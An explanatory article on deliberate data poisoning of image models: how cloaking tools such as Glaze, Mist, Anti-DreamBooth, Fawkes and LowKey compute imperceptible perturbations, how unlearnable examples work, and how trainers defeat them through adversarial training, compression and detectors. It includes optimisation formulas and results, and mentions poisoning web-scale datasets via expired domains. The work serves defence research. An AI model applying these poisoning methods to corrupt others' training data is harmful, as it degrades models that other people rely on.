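# What style-cloaking tools reveal about defending models against deliberate data poisoning

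## How image generators are trained and how training data is poisoned

Artists use style cloaking to interfere with image generators that learn from their work. Before posting a picture online, the artist runs it through a program that adds a cloak, a small, calculated change to the pixels that is hard for a person to see and is meant to make a model that trains on the picture learn something false about the artist's style. The best-known program is Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023. By June of that year, artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times (Shan, Cryan et al., *Glaze*, 2023). The cloak targets style mimicry, in which someone trains a model on an artist's pictures to generate new ones in the same style.

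Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In security terms, an artist who cloaks their images is therefore the attacker, even if our sympathies lie with the artist, and the imitator who tries to strip out the cloak or train in spite of it is the defender. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective tools for images, reflects this reversal in its title. The mathematics is the same regardless of who is in the right. A company that trains on pictures from the open web has to defend against strangers who plant altered ones there for worse reasons, and the fight over artists' cloaks provides a public record of how well one kind of poison withstands attempts to remove or overcome it.

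### From caption to picture

Cloaks mostly target latent diffusion models, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Stable Diffusion, the open model that most imitators used when Glaze came out, is one of them.

Training starts with an encoder, which turns pixels into compact numerical features and shrinks the picture by a fixed factor on each side. At a factor of 8, an image 512 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid with a few numbers in each cell. This grid is called the latent. The training program then adds random noise to the latent, in an amount set by a randomly drawn step number. A second network, the denoiser, predicts the added noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the picture's caption. To generate a new picture, the user supplies only a caption. The program starts from pure noise, removes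 some of the predicted noise at each of many steps, and passes the clean latent to a decoder, which turns it into pixels.

Training adjusts the denoiser to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The image is $x$ and the encoder is $\mathcal{E}$, so $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the clean latent. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The step $t$ is a whole number picked at random from 1 to some maximum, each equally likely, and $z_t$ is the latent with step $t$'s amount of noise added. The caption is $y$, and $\tau_\theta$ is the network that turns it into numbers. The denoiser is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The double-bar term is the sum of the squared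 differences between the true and predicted noise across all entries, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that sum over images, captions, noise and steps. This loss is still in use. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, a November 2026 study of cloaks, describes training on an artist's work with it.

The denoiser trains on the latent that the encoder returns for each picture, rather than on the pixels. If someone alters the pixels so that the encoder returns the latent of a different-looking image, the denoiser learns from that other image, and the loss may not reveal the change. Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder to drop imperceptible detail, which should make this kind of cloak difficult to create. It works to the extent that some imperceptible detail gets through. They also pointed out that a developer can train the encoder once and reuse it for many generators. This helps artists, who can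 compute a cloak on a public copy of the encoder that an imitator will probably use. Other cloaks target the denoiser with pixel changes that increase the loss.

### Why about twenty pictures are enough

A base model, meaning a general model trained on a very large dataset before anyone adapts it, needs a fair number of pictures to learn a style. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Retraining the models with different numbers of pictures would have cost millions of dollars, so they took two sets of 400 art styles, ranked the styles by how often each appeared in the training data, and generated pictures in each. They then looked for the count above which the generated pictures resembled the style much more closely. That count was 112 to 241 images, depending on the version and on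 whether the styles were classical or modern. These figures are rough estimates, because the method assumes that every picture of a style teaches the model equally much and that all styles are about equally hard to learn.

Typing an artist's name into a prompt usually won't produce a good imitation if the dataset contains few of that artist's pictures. An imitator can instead fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a small set of the artist's work. Shan and colleagues report in the Glaze paper that as few as 20 pieces are enough, and that fine-tuning took them 18.3 minutes on average on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

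So few images are enough because the base model has already learned almost everything it needs. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this with objects and pets in *DreamBooth*. They took three to five photographs of one particular dog and captioned each with a rare string of characters followed by the word "dog". After about 1,000 training steps, which took roughly five minutes on a data-centre chip, the model could draw that dog in new places and poses. It had already been trained on countless dogs, so it only had to learn which one the string referred to. When they left out the word "dog" or used a wrong one, training took longer and the results got worse, which is decent evidence that the model was relying on its earlier training. Style is presumably similar, in that a model that can already draw thick brushstrokes and muted palettes only has to learn a name for one combination of them.

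Fine-tuning also repeats the same images many times. In the Glaze experiments on historical painters, the model trained on 24 paintings per artist for 3,000 steps, with 32 pictures in each step, or about 4,000 passes over every painting. If the cloaks push all 24 latents the same way, the model trains on that misleading shift about 4,000 times per painting.

Imitators now need less training and fewer images than they once did. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* describes fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters that let an imitator avoid retraining the whole network, and cites methods that copy a style from a single artwork.

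### How invisible changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, calculated from the model itself, that looks tiny to a person but has a large effect on the model. In a toy case, a feature is a weighted sum of an image's brightness values, which run from 0 to 255, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising two values with positive weights by 2 and lowering two with negative weights by 2 makes changes too small for most people to notice, but each change increases the feature by 0.02, for a total of 0.08.

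A colour image 512 pixels square has 786,432 such values. Changing them all this way raises the feature by about 15,700, whereas changing a single value from 0 to 255 moves it by 2.55. Adding or subtracting 2 at random for every value typically moves the feature by about 18, because most of the changes cancel out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, even if the largest change to any one input stays the same. For a real network, they used the gradient to find which direction to nudge each pixel to increase the model's error. Nudges no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph. With larger nudges, on handwritten digits, their attack gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. Training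 the same kind of network on randomly perturbed digits reduced the error rate only to 86.2%.

Real networks are not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) worked out exactly how networks respond along the line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the response bends more often in that direction than in random ones. That is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. The toy sum still helps explain how small changes add up, and a cloaking program handles the bends by taking many small steps (500 in Glaze) and recomputing the gradient after each. Cloaking differs from the classifier attacks mainly in timing, since those attacks fool a finished model, whereas a cloak is added to a picture that someone will later train on.

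Every cloak has a perturbation budget, the largest visible change it may make to the image. The simplest budget caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel arithmetic tracks eyesight poorly, though: blurring a picture is obvious to the eye and barely moves the numbers. Glaze therefore measures its budget with LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*:

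$$\text{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_{l}\;\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\;\big\|w_l\odot(u_{l,i}-v_{l,i})\big\|^2$$

The program feeds both images, $a$ and $b$, to an image-recognition network. Each layer $l$ outputs a grid of cells, numbered by $i$, with a list of activations in each cell. The program rescales each list to length one, giving $u_{l,i}$ for $a$ and $v_{l,i}$ for $b$. It multiplies the difference between the two lists entry by entry ($\odot$) by the weights $w_l$, averages the squared length of the result over the grid, and sums these averages over the layers to get a score, which is 0 for identical images.

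Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Before that fitting, the networks' choices matched human judgments 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. LPIPS is therefore modestly better than pixel distance, but they tuned it on distortions such as blur, noise and compression, not on cloaks.

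For Glaze, Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and cloaked pictures. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, more than 92% were willing to post the cloaked version. At 0.2, where the cloak is plainly visible, 32.8% still were. A hostile poisoner works under a looser limit, because the picture only has to get into the dataset and nobody has to like it.

### Kinds of poison

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning predates image generators. The first known case, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms.

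Some poisoners want general degradation, which makes a model worse at everything. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from ordinary mail, and it began to reject legitimate messages. Standard accuracy checks usually reveal this damage. Others use targeted corruption, which changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs, so the system seems to work for most users, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, a 2017 attack, researchers added a trigger, a small patch, to some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained classifier then gave that label to anything with the patch on it.

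Poisoned data also differs in whether its labels are correct. In mislabelled poison, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls "dirty-label", the poisoner pairs an input with a label they choose, such as a photograph of a cat with the caption "dog". A person who looks at the pair can spot the mismatch. In clean-label poison, the caption still looks correct and the poison is entirely in the pixels. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because poisoners often do not control the labels.

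A style cloak is a targeted clean-label poison. The artist does not need to write the caption. When Shan and colleagues simulated an imitator in the Glaze experiments, they used software to caption each painting, then added the artist's name. The software described cloaked paintings correctly, so checking the captions against the pictures would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Two training situations

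How much damage a poison does depends on what else is in the training set. Someone fine-tuning a model to imitate an artist typically has 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures, and tools like Glaze are designed on the assumption that most or all of them are cloaked, as Shan, Ding and colleagues note in *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on poisoning base models. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) favored the artist in the same way when they tested several cloaks in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, where all 18 pictures per artist were cloaked. Such fine-tuning sets contain almost no clean data to dilute the poison.

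On the other hand, the imitator has only a handful of pictures to clean, knows which style to look for, and can judge every attempt by eye. Each run takes twenty minutes, so the imitator can easily try again after a failure. The artist gets only one try, because the artist can't change the cloak on a picture that someone has already downloaded.

Base-model training is the opposite in most of these respects. The datasets contain 500 million to 5 billion images, and only a tiny fraction are poisoned. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. Clean images would outnumber them ten thousand to one overall, but not necessarily among the images for a single word, which is what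 Nightshade exploits.

The company training the model cannot look at every picture and does not know which concept someone has targeted, if anyone has. Starting over is also expensive, as the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. Developers commonly keep updating an existing model with newly collected data, which gives poisoners new chances to insert images. Filtering also removes good data. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it would discard 50 million of them from a dataset of five billion.

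## 2020 to 2022: cloaks against face recognition and their defeat

Researchers cloaked faces before they cloaked paintings. By early 2020 the company Clearview.ai had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web and trained a model to recognise the people in them. The University of Chicago group that later built Glaze responded with Fawkes, a program that lets people cloak their photos before posting them. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021.

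### How a cloak moves a face

Like an image generator, a face recogniser has an encoder, which is meant to give similar features to photos of the same person. To identify a stranger, the system compares the features of a new photo with those of photos it has names for, either by picking the closest match or by training a small classifier on top of the encoder. The cloak goes on the named photos. The user can't control the new photo, which may come from a street camera, so it stays uncloaked.

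Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, compute each cloak by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{E}(x_T),\ \mathcal{E}(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

The user's photo is $x$, the cloak is $\delta$, and $x\oplus\delta$ is the cloaked photo. $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, $x_T$ is a photo of someone else, Dist is the distance between two lists of features, and $\rho$ is the perturbation budget. The program looks for a barely visible change that makes the user's features resemble the other person's. It picks that person from a public dataset because their features are very unlike the user's.

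A face recognition system trained on cloaked photos learns to associate the user's name with the wrong features. Given an ordinary photo of the user, it then picks the person whose features are closest. This only works if someone else's features are reasonably close. With only two people in the system, the cloak worked 68% of the time, and with more than six it worked over 99%.

When the user and the tracker had the same encoder, the tracker's model misidentified every uncloaked photo of the user. Cloaks were weaker when the encoders differed, so Shan and colleagues computed them on an encoder hardened by adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to cause mistakes. This raised protection to at least 95%. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to face services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none recognised the co-author in any of 32 uncloaked photos.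 Cloaks from an unhardened encoder had given 100% protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and 0% against Face++.

The paper also reports that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photos were uncloaked, and that it was 64% against a tracker whose encoder was hardened much more than the user's. The team said Fawkes was not future-proof.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) pushes a photo's features as far as it can from where they started, rather than toward another person's. It does this in four encoders at once, with a penalty for visible change measured by LPIPS. It uses both the original photo and a blurred copy, which favours smooth changes that survive filtering. The researchers cloaked the photos of 100 people in a collection of 530 celebrities, and added photos of strangers for the Amazon test. Amazon's service had the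 right person among its 50 closest matches for 2.4% of ordinary photos, compared with 95.4% without cloaking. Microsoft's service recognised 0.1%, down from 90.5%.

Fawkes did badly in the same test. Amazon's top match was correct for 77.5% of the photos of Fawkes users, and Microsoft's for 74.2%. Two teams had tested the same program on the same companies' services and got nearly opposite results. Test size probably explains part of the difference, since the Fawkes team had cloaked only one person's photos. LowKey had trouble with full-size photos. Even at LowKey's strongest setting, Amazon's top 50 matches included the right person 32.5% of the time.

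### Unlearnable examples

Fawkes and LowKey protect one person at a time. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to make a whole dataset useless for training. They made the images too easy to classify by adding a faint pattern to each one that predicts its label. The network can then reduce its error by learning the pattern and ignoring the content. This shortcut fails on ordinary images, which don't have the pattern.

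They compute the noise with a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an image from the clean dataset $\mathcal{D}_c$, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is the noise, whose size $\epsilon$ limits. The inner level adjusts the noise to make the network more confident in the correct label. The outer level trains the network on the noised images. Both levels minimize the same loss, whereas in adversarial training the inner level maximizes it.

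For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the program trains the network for 10 steps, adjusts each image's noise in 20 small steps, and repeats until the network's error is below 1%. The network has to stay undertrained for most of this process because otherwise it would recognise the images from their content, and the noise would add nothing.

A network trained on the noised images classified 19.93% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.77% after training on clean images and 10% for random guessing. Noise designed to increase the error, added separately to each image, did not stop the network from learning.

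The effect depends on adding noise to nearly all the training images. With noise on 80% of them, accuracy was 86.85%, slightly better than the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone, so the noised images added little but didn't undermine what the model learned from the clean ones. Huang and colleagues also added noise to the photos of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still tell fairly well whether two photos showed the same person from that group, because its encoder had learned about faces from the other 10,525 people.

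Adversarial training undid most of the damage. The trainer alters each image during training to raise the network's error, so the network learns not to rely on faint patterns, including the planted one. Huang and colleagues themselves reported that this restored accuracy to about 85%. In response, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's alterations. Computing this noise adds a third level to the optimisation.

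Ordinary image processing also worked. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 and reported these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| What the trainer does | Clean training data | Huang and colleagues' noise | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 94.59% | 10.10% | 29.00% |
| Converts images to greyscale | 92.80% | 69.29% | 69.83% |
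| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 90.89% | 87.82% | 77.65% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 85.22% | 84.80% | 84.15% |
| Adversarial training | 84.19% | 84.28% | 85.93% |

In this test the robust version gave no protection against adversarial training, the method it was designed to resist. The greyscale results are less settled, because *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) found that both kinds of noise, when generated with the robust version's code, withstood greyscale conversion better than the 2023 paper that proposed the conversion had reported. The 2024 paper's network, which compresses each image heavily and then redraws it, raised accuracy on Huang and colleagues' noise from 12.26% to 91.42%.

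Newer noise withstands some of these countermeasures. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracy near random guessing on ImageNet images even after JPEG compression combined with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail.

### What the provable versions guarantee

Noise designers want a guarantee that covers every training method, including untried ones. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) showed why testing isn't enough. They fine-tuned a network trained on Huang and colleagues' noise, using 5% to 10% of the clean images and keeping the weights close to their starting values. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%.

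For their guarantee, the designer trains a stand-in network on the noised data, adds random numbers to its weights 1,000 times, and measures each variant's accuracy on clean images. The guaranteed ceiling $l$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[A(\hat\theta+\varepsilon)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

The stand-in's weights are $\hat\theta$, $A$ is accuracy on clean images, $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If someone shifts the stand-in's weights by a distance of at most $\eta$ and then adds fresh noise of the same kind, the resulting network's accuracy is at most $l$ with probability at least $q$. For Wang and colleagues' own noise on CIFAR-10, $l$ was 13.72% with $q=0.9$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$.

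The 90% applies to weights drawn at random, which is not how trainers arrive at theirs. Huang and colleagues' noise had a ceiling of 9.02% at the same settings, yet Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning can restore most of the accuracy within that distance. Wang and colleagues' own noise held up much better. Fine-tuning on clean images raised the stand-in's accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. But a trainer who uses a different architecture, or compresses the images first, may end up outside the region the guarantee covers.

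In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make images that no classifier could learn from. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, and it rises as classes overlap. Their program increases the overlap between images of different classes, and they prove that this cannot lower their estimate of the Bayes error. But they measure the overlap in the features of one chosen encoder. People can still sort the altered images correctly, so some way of telling the classes apart must remain.

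Their noise does reduce accuracy when noised images are mixed with clean ones. Training on CIFAR-10 with half the images noised gave 69.68% accuracy, while training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%. A trainer who can find and discard the noised half therefore recovers the lost accuracy. On a fully noised dataset, ordinary training reached 28.12% and adversarial training reached 74.5%.

### Copying the tool, or waiting

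*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey against a trainer who can respond. In each run, one of 530 celebrities had all of their training photos cloaked, and the others had none cloaked. The recogniser gave each uncloaked test photo the name on the closest training photo. Averaged over 20 celebrities, its error rate was 55% to 77% for the protected person, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

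In the first experiment, the trainer ran public photos of 265 other people through their own copies of Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned the encoder for 500 steps to give the cloaked and ordinary versions of each face the same, correct name. This required being able to run the two programs, but not knowing how they work. Afterwards, the error rate for people who cloaked was no higher than for the average user. The same encoder also resisted the cloaks on a second collection of 150 celebrities. Photos of fifty people were enough to train the encoder against the newer version of Fawkes.

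This is easier than adversarial training, in which the alterations keep adapting to the model as it learns, because the cloak is fixed.

The trainer can also build a detector for cloaked photos. One detector, trained on photos of 25 people, caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, with a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. A detector trained only on photos cloaked with LowKey caught 43.9% of those cloaked with Fawkes, so it helps the trainer to know which tool people are using.

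In the second experiment, the trainer ignores cloaks and waits for a better recogniser. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error only on the encoder it had targeted. The April 2021 update caused 100% error on its new target and also worked on several older encoders. It failed against a newer encoder, MagFace, and against CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but caused an error rate of only 16% on the fine-tuned CLIP.

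These results are weaker evidence about waiting for newer models than they seem, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. They show only that the cloaks failed on encoders their designers hadn't targeted.

In a side experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly, though they attacked already trained classifiers and did no poisoning. They altered images to fool four classifiers available in 2015, then tested later classifiers on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly. One from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of unaltered images.

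Updating the cloak didn't help people who had already posted photos with the old one. The new version had completely defeated one encoder, but that encoder was wrong only 6% of the time when half of a user's photos had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one.

### The second-mover argument

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no cloak of this kind can protect people from face recognition. The trainer has a second-mover advantage, the benefit of choosing a method after the other side's move is fixed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

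1. Once a trainer has copied a cloaked photo, its owner can't change the cloak.
2. The trainer chooses a training method afterwards, and can keep the photo and try again whenever a better method appears.
3. The photo stays useful in the meantime. A system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.
4. For any particular cloak, a method that defeats it will turn up, because the trainer copies the tool or because recognisers improve.

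A cloak protects a photo only until the trainer has a method that defeats it, and then every cloaked photo already collected loses its protection. The trainer can apply that method to old photos and ignore new ones, so better cloaks don't start an arms race. Most people also had uncloaked photos online before Fawkes existed, and a single one was enough to greatly reduce the protection.

The first three premises are hard to dispute for faces. The fourth is a forecast, and the face experiments that support it tested two tools and a few encoders. It also assumes that the trainer will be willing and able to use the method once it is available.

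A trainer who doesn't know that anyone is using cloaks has no reason to copy the tool, and may never notice a problem, since 50 misidentified people among 10,575 barely change the overall accuracy. Better recognisers help such a trainer only if they happen to resist the cloak. In the CLIP experiment, the model was more than 95% accurate after plain fine-tuning on faces but lost most of its resistance to cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues got the 16% error rate by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which lowered accuracy on ordinary photos to 92%. A trainer who cared only about accuracy would have picked the vulnerable version.

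Even a trainer who doesn't know about cloaking may adapt to it by accident. Many users will have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online under the same name, and an encoder trained on both learns to treat them alike.

Making each user's cloak depend on a secret random number might also keep a trainer from defeating the tool by copying it, because learning to resist one person's cloak might not help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept this as a possible exception, but neither Fawkes nor LowKey works that way, and designing such a cloak was an open problem. The trainer could also still wait for better models.

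A face-recognition company can retrain by swapping in a new encoder and running its stored photos through it. A trainer who has deleted the photos or already released the model can't undo the cloak's effect. Even when retraining is possible, the cloak keeps working until it happens, which might give a hostile poisoner enough time.

Cloaks can also succeed because defending against them is too burdensome. Adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 95% to 85%, and such a loss affects every user of the model even if only a few people cloak their images. The face experiments used a much less burdensome defence, running the accurate recogniser first and the robust one only when the first gave a low-confidence result. With the threshold set so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos went through both, the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted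 the cloaks. Discarding cloaked photos is less burdensome still, but if the trainer has no other photos of that person, the model can't learn to recognise their face, which is what the person wanted.

An artist's published style can stay useful to an imitator for years, much as a face can to a tracker. The Glaze team tested their cloak against this kind of robust training in 2023.

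## 2023: how Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth work, and their first tests

Professional artists asked the University of Chicago group for help in September 2022. The group already had a face cloak, Fawkes, so one option was to use it on paintings. To test it, Shan and colleagues replaced the face recogniser's encoder with an image generator's, used a random painting by another artist as the target, and allowed the same visible change as for Glaze. Artists who viewed the resulting imitations rated the protection successful in only 41.0% of cases. LowKey did worse, as did PhotoGuard, a cloak against AI photo editing that pushes an image's features towards zero.

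Their explanation is that the two kinds of encoder keep different information. A face recogniser only has to tell people apart, so its features are mostly about identity. A generator's encoder has to keep enough for the decoder to redraw the whole picture, including objects, their positions, colours and style. If the picture shows a harbour and the target is someone else's portrait, the cloak uses most of its perturbation budget to make boats look like a face. This doesn't help the artist, who needs to stop an imitator's model from copying the style, not from drawing boats.

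### How Glaze computes a cloak

Ideally, the cloak would change only the features that carry style, but nobody knows which those are. They probably vary by style, with colour mattering more in impressionism and shape in cubism. Glaze therefore makes a second version of the picture that differs from the original mainly in style, and uses that version as the target.

The program first chooses a target style. For the paper's experiments, Shan and colleagues collected 1,119 candidates by searching a public art dataset for artists and genres. The program averages the features of a few example pictures from each candidate, does the same for the artist's own work, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's average. It then picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's own would be useless, since most people can't tell an impressionist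 painting from a Fauvist one. The artist should keep the same target for every picture, so that all the cloaks push the model in the same direction.

Next, the program restyles the picture. It gives Stable Diffusion the original and a prompt such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh", and gets back roughly the same scene in the new style. It then searches for a cloak that gives the original picture the features of the restyled one:

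$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(x_T)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\;+\;\alpha\cdot\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_T$ the restyled version, $\delta$ the cloak and $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the cloaked picture and those of the restyled version. The second penalizes visible change beyond the perturbation budget $p$, with weight $\alpha$. With a budget of 0.05, a cloak with an LPIPS score of 0.04 incurs no penalty, and one with a score of 0.07 incurs a penalty of $0.02\alpha$. The budget is therefore a soft limit, which the program can exceed if doing so reduces the first term by more than the penalty.

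Apart from the penalty, this is the Fawkes formula with a better target. Both pictures show the same harbour, so most of the distance between their features should come from style, and most of the budget goes to changing style. Some presumably still goes to changing content, because restyling isn't perfect. The search took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

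### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, also attack the encoder, but they don't restyle anything. Every picture gets the same target, an image densely covered with the word "MIST". They add a second goal, which is to increase the denoiser's error:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \; w\,L(x+\delta)-\big\|\mathcal{E}(x_M)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 17/255$$

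$L(x+\delta)$ is the generator's ordinary training loss on the cloaked picture, $x_M$ is the target image, and $w$ sets the balance between the two goals. The limit allows each pixel value to change by at most 17 on the 0-to-255 scale. The program takes 100 steps, and each step moves every value up or down by 1, depending on the sign of the gradient.

A plain black target gave the weakest protection, and Liang and Wu recommend target images with high contrast and sharp edges. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Mist's changes as more visible than Glaze's and less tuned to what artists will tolerate.

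The denoiser term comes from an earlier method, AdvDM. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested AdvDM mainly against textual inversion, in which the imitator leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new "word", a list of numbers that makes the model draw the style when it appears in a prompt. AdvDM draws random noise and a random step number, measures the denoiser's error, nudges the pixels to increase that error, and repeats. With changes of at most 4 per pixel value, the share of generated pictures that resembled the training photos of aeroplanes fell from 66% to 9%.

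Liang and Wu compared the two terms, mainly on Van Gogh's paintings. The table gives the share of generated pictures that scored as similar to the originals on an automatic measure, so lower is better for the artist. For the cropped columns, the imitator cut 64 pixels from each edge of the picture and enlarged it to its old size before training.

| Cloak | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
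|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder term only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both terms, default balance | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Denoiser term only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The denoiser term worked best when the model stayed fixed and worst when the imitator fine-tuned it. That makes sense because DreamBooth changes the denoiser but normally leaves the encoder unchanged. Cropping removed the denoiser-only cloak's remaining effect under DreamBooth, and most of the default cloak's effect too. Liang and Wu nevertheless concluded from sample pictures that Mist withstood cropping and Glaze did not. Each number comes from about fifty generated pictures, mostly in the style of a painter the base model already knew, so the small differences don't mean much.

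Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, set out to protect people's faces from fake photos, though others have since used their method on art. They attack the denoiser alone, and they deal with the problem that fine-tuning changes it. They want cloaks $\delta_i$ that leave the fine-tuned model as bad as possible at reconstructing the clean photos $x_i$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(\theta^*,\,x_i)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

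$L_{\text{DB}}$ is DreamBooth's training loss, and $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of a model that someone has fine-tuned on the cloaked photos. The difficulty is that every change to the cloaks changes $\theta^*$. Solving this exactly would mean running a full fine-tuning for every small adjustment, so the program approximates it by alternating between the two:

1. It copies a stand-in model and fine-tunes the copy on a few clean photos of the person.
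2. It adjusts the cloaks in small steps to increase the copy's error on the cloaked photos.
3. It fine-tunes the stand-in itself on the newly cloaked photos, as an imitator would.
4. It goes back to the first step, for 50 rounds in all.

Van Le and colleagues cloaked four photos of each of 50 people in one face dataset, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on each person's set. A face detector found no face in 63% of the generated pictures, compared with 7% without cloaks. On a second dataset, the figure rose only from 10% to 31%. Forty volunteers looked at six pictures of each person from the first dataset. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without cloaks and 0.42 with cloaks.

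The cloak was weaker when the imitator's setup differed from the one it was designed for. Changing the made-up word for the person from "sks" to "t@t" lowered the figure from 63% to 34%. With one clean photo among the four, the figure was 50%, and with three it was 8%, about the same as with no cloak.

Van Le and colleagues write that blurring and JPEG compression weaken the cloak only slightly, but their results suggest a larger effect. At JPEG quality 50, the detector failed on 11% of pictures, close to the 7% without a cloak. They rely instead on an automatic quality score, which stayed poor. But a model trained on compressed photos may learn to draw compression marks, and they give no score for uncloaked photos compressed the same way. So it isn't clear whether the cloak or the compression made the pictures worse.

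It's a bit surprising that increasing the error works against image generators, because when Huang and colleagues added error-increasing noise to a classifier's training images, the classifier learned anyway. This is probably because a classifier can ignore noise that doesn't help it predict the label, while a generator has to learn to reproduce everything in the picture, including the noise.

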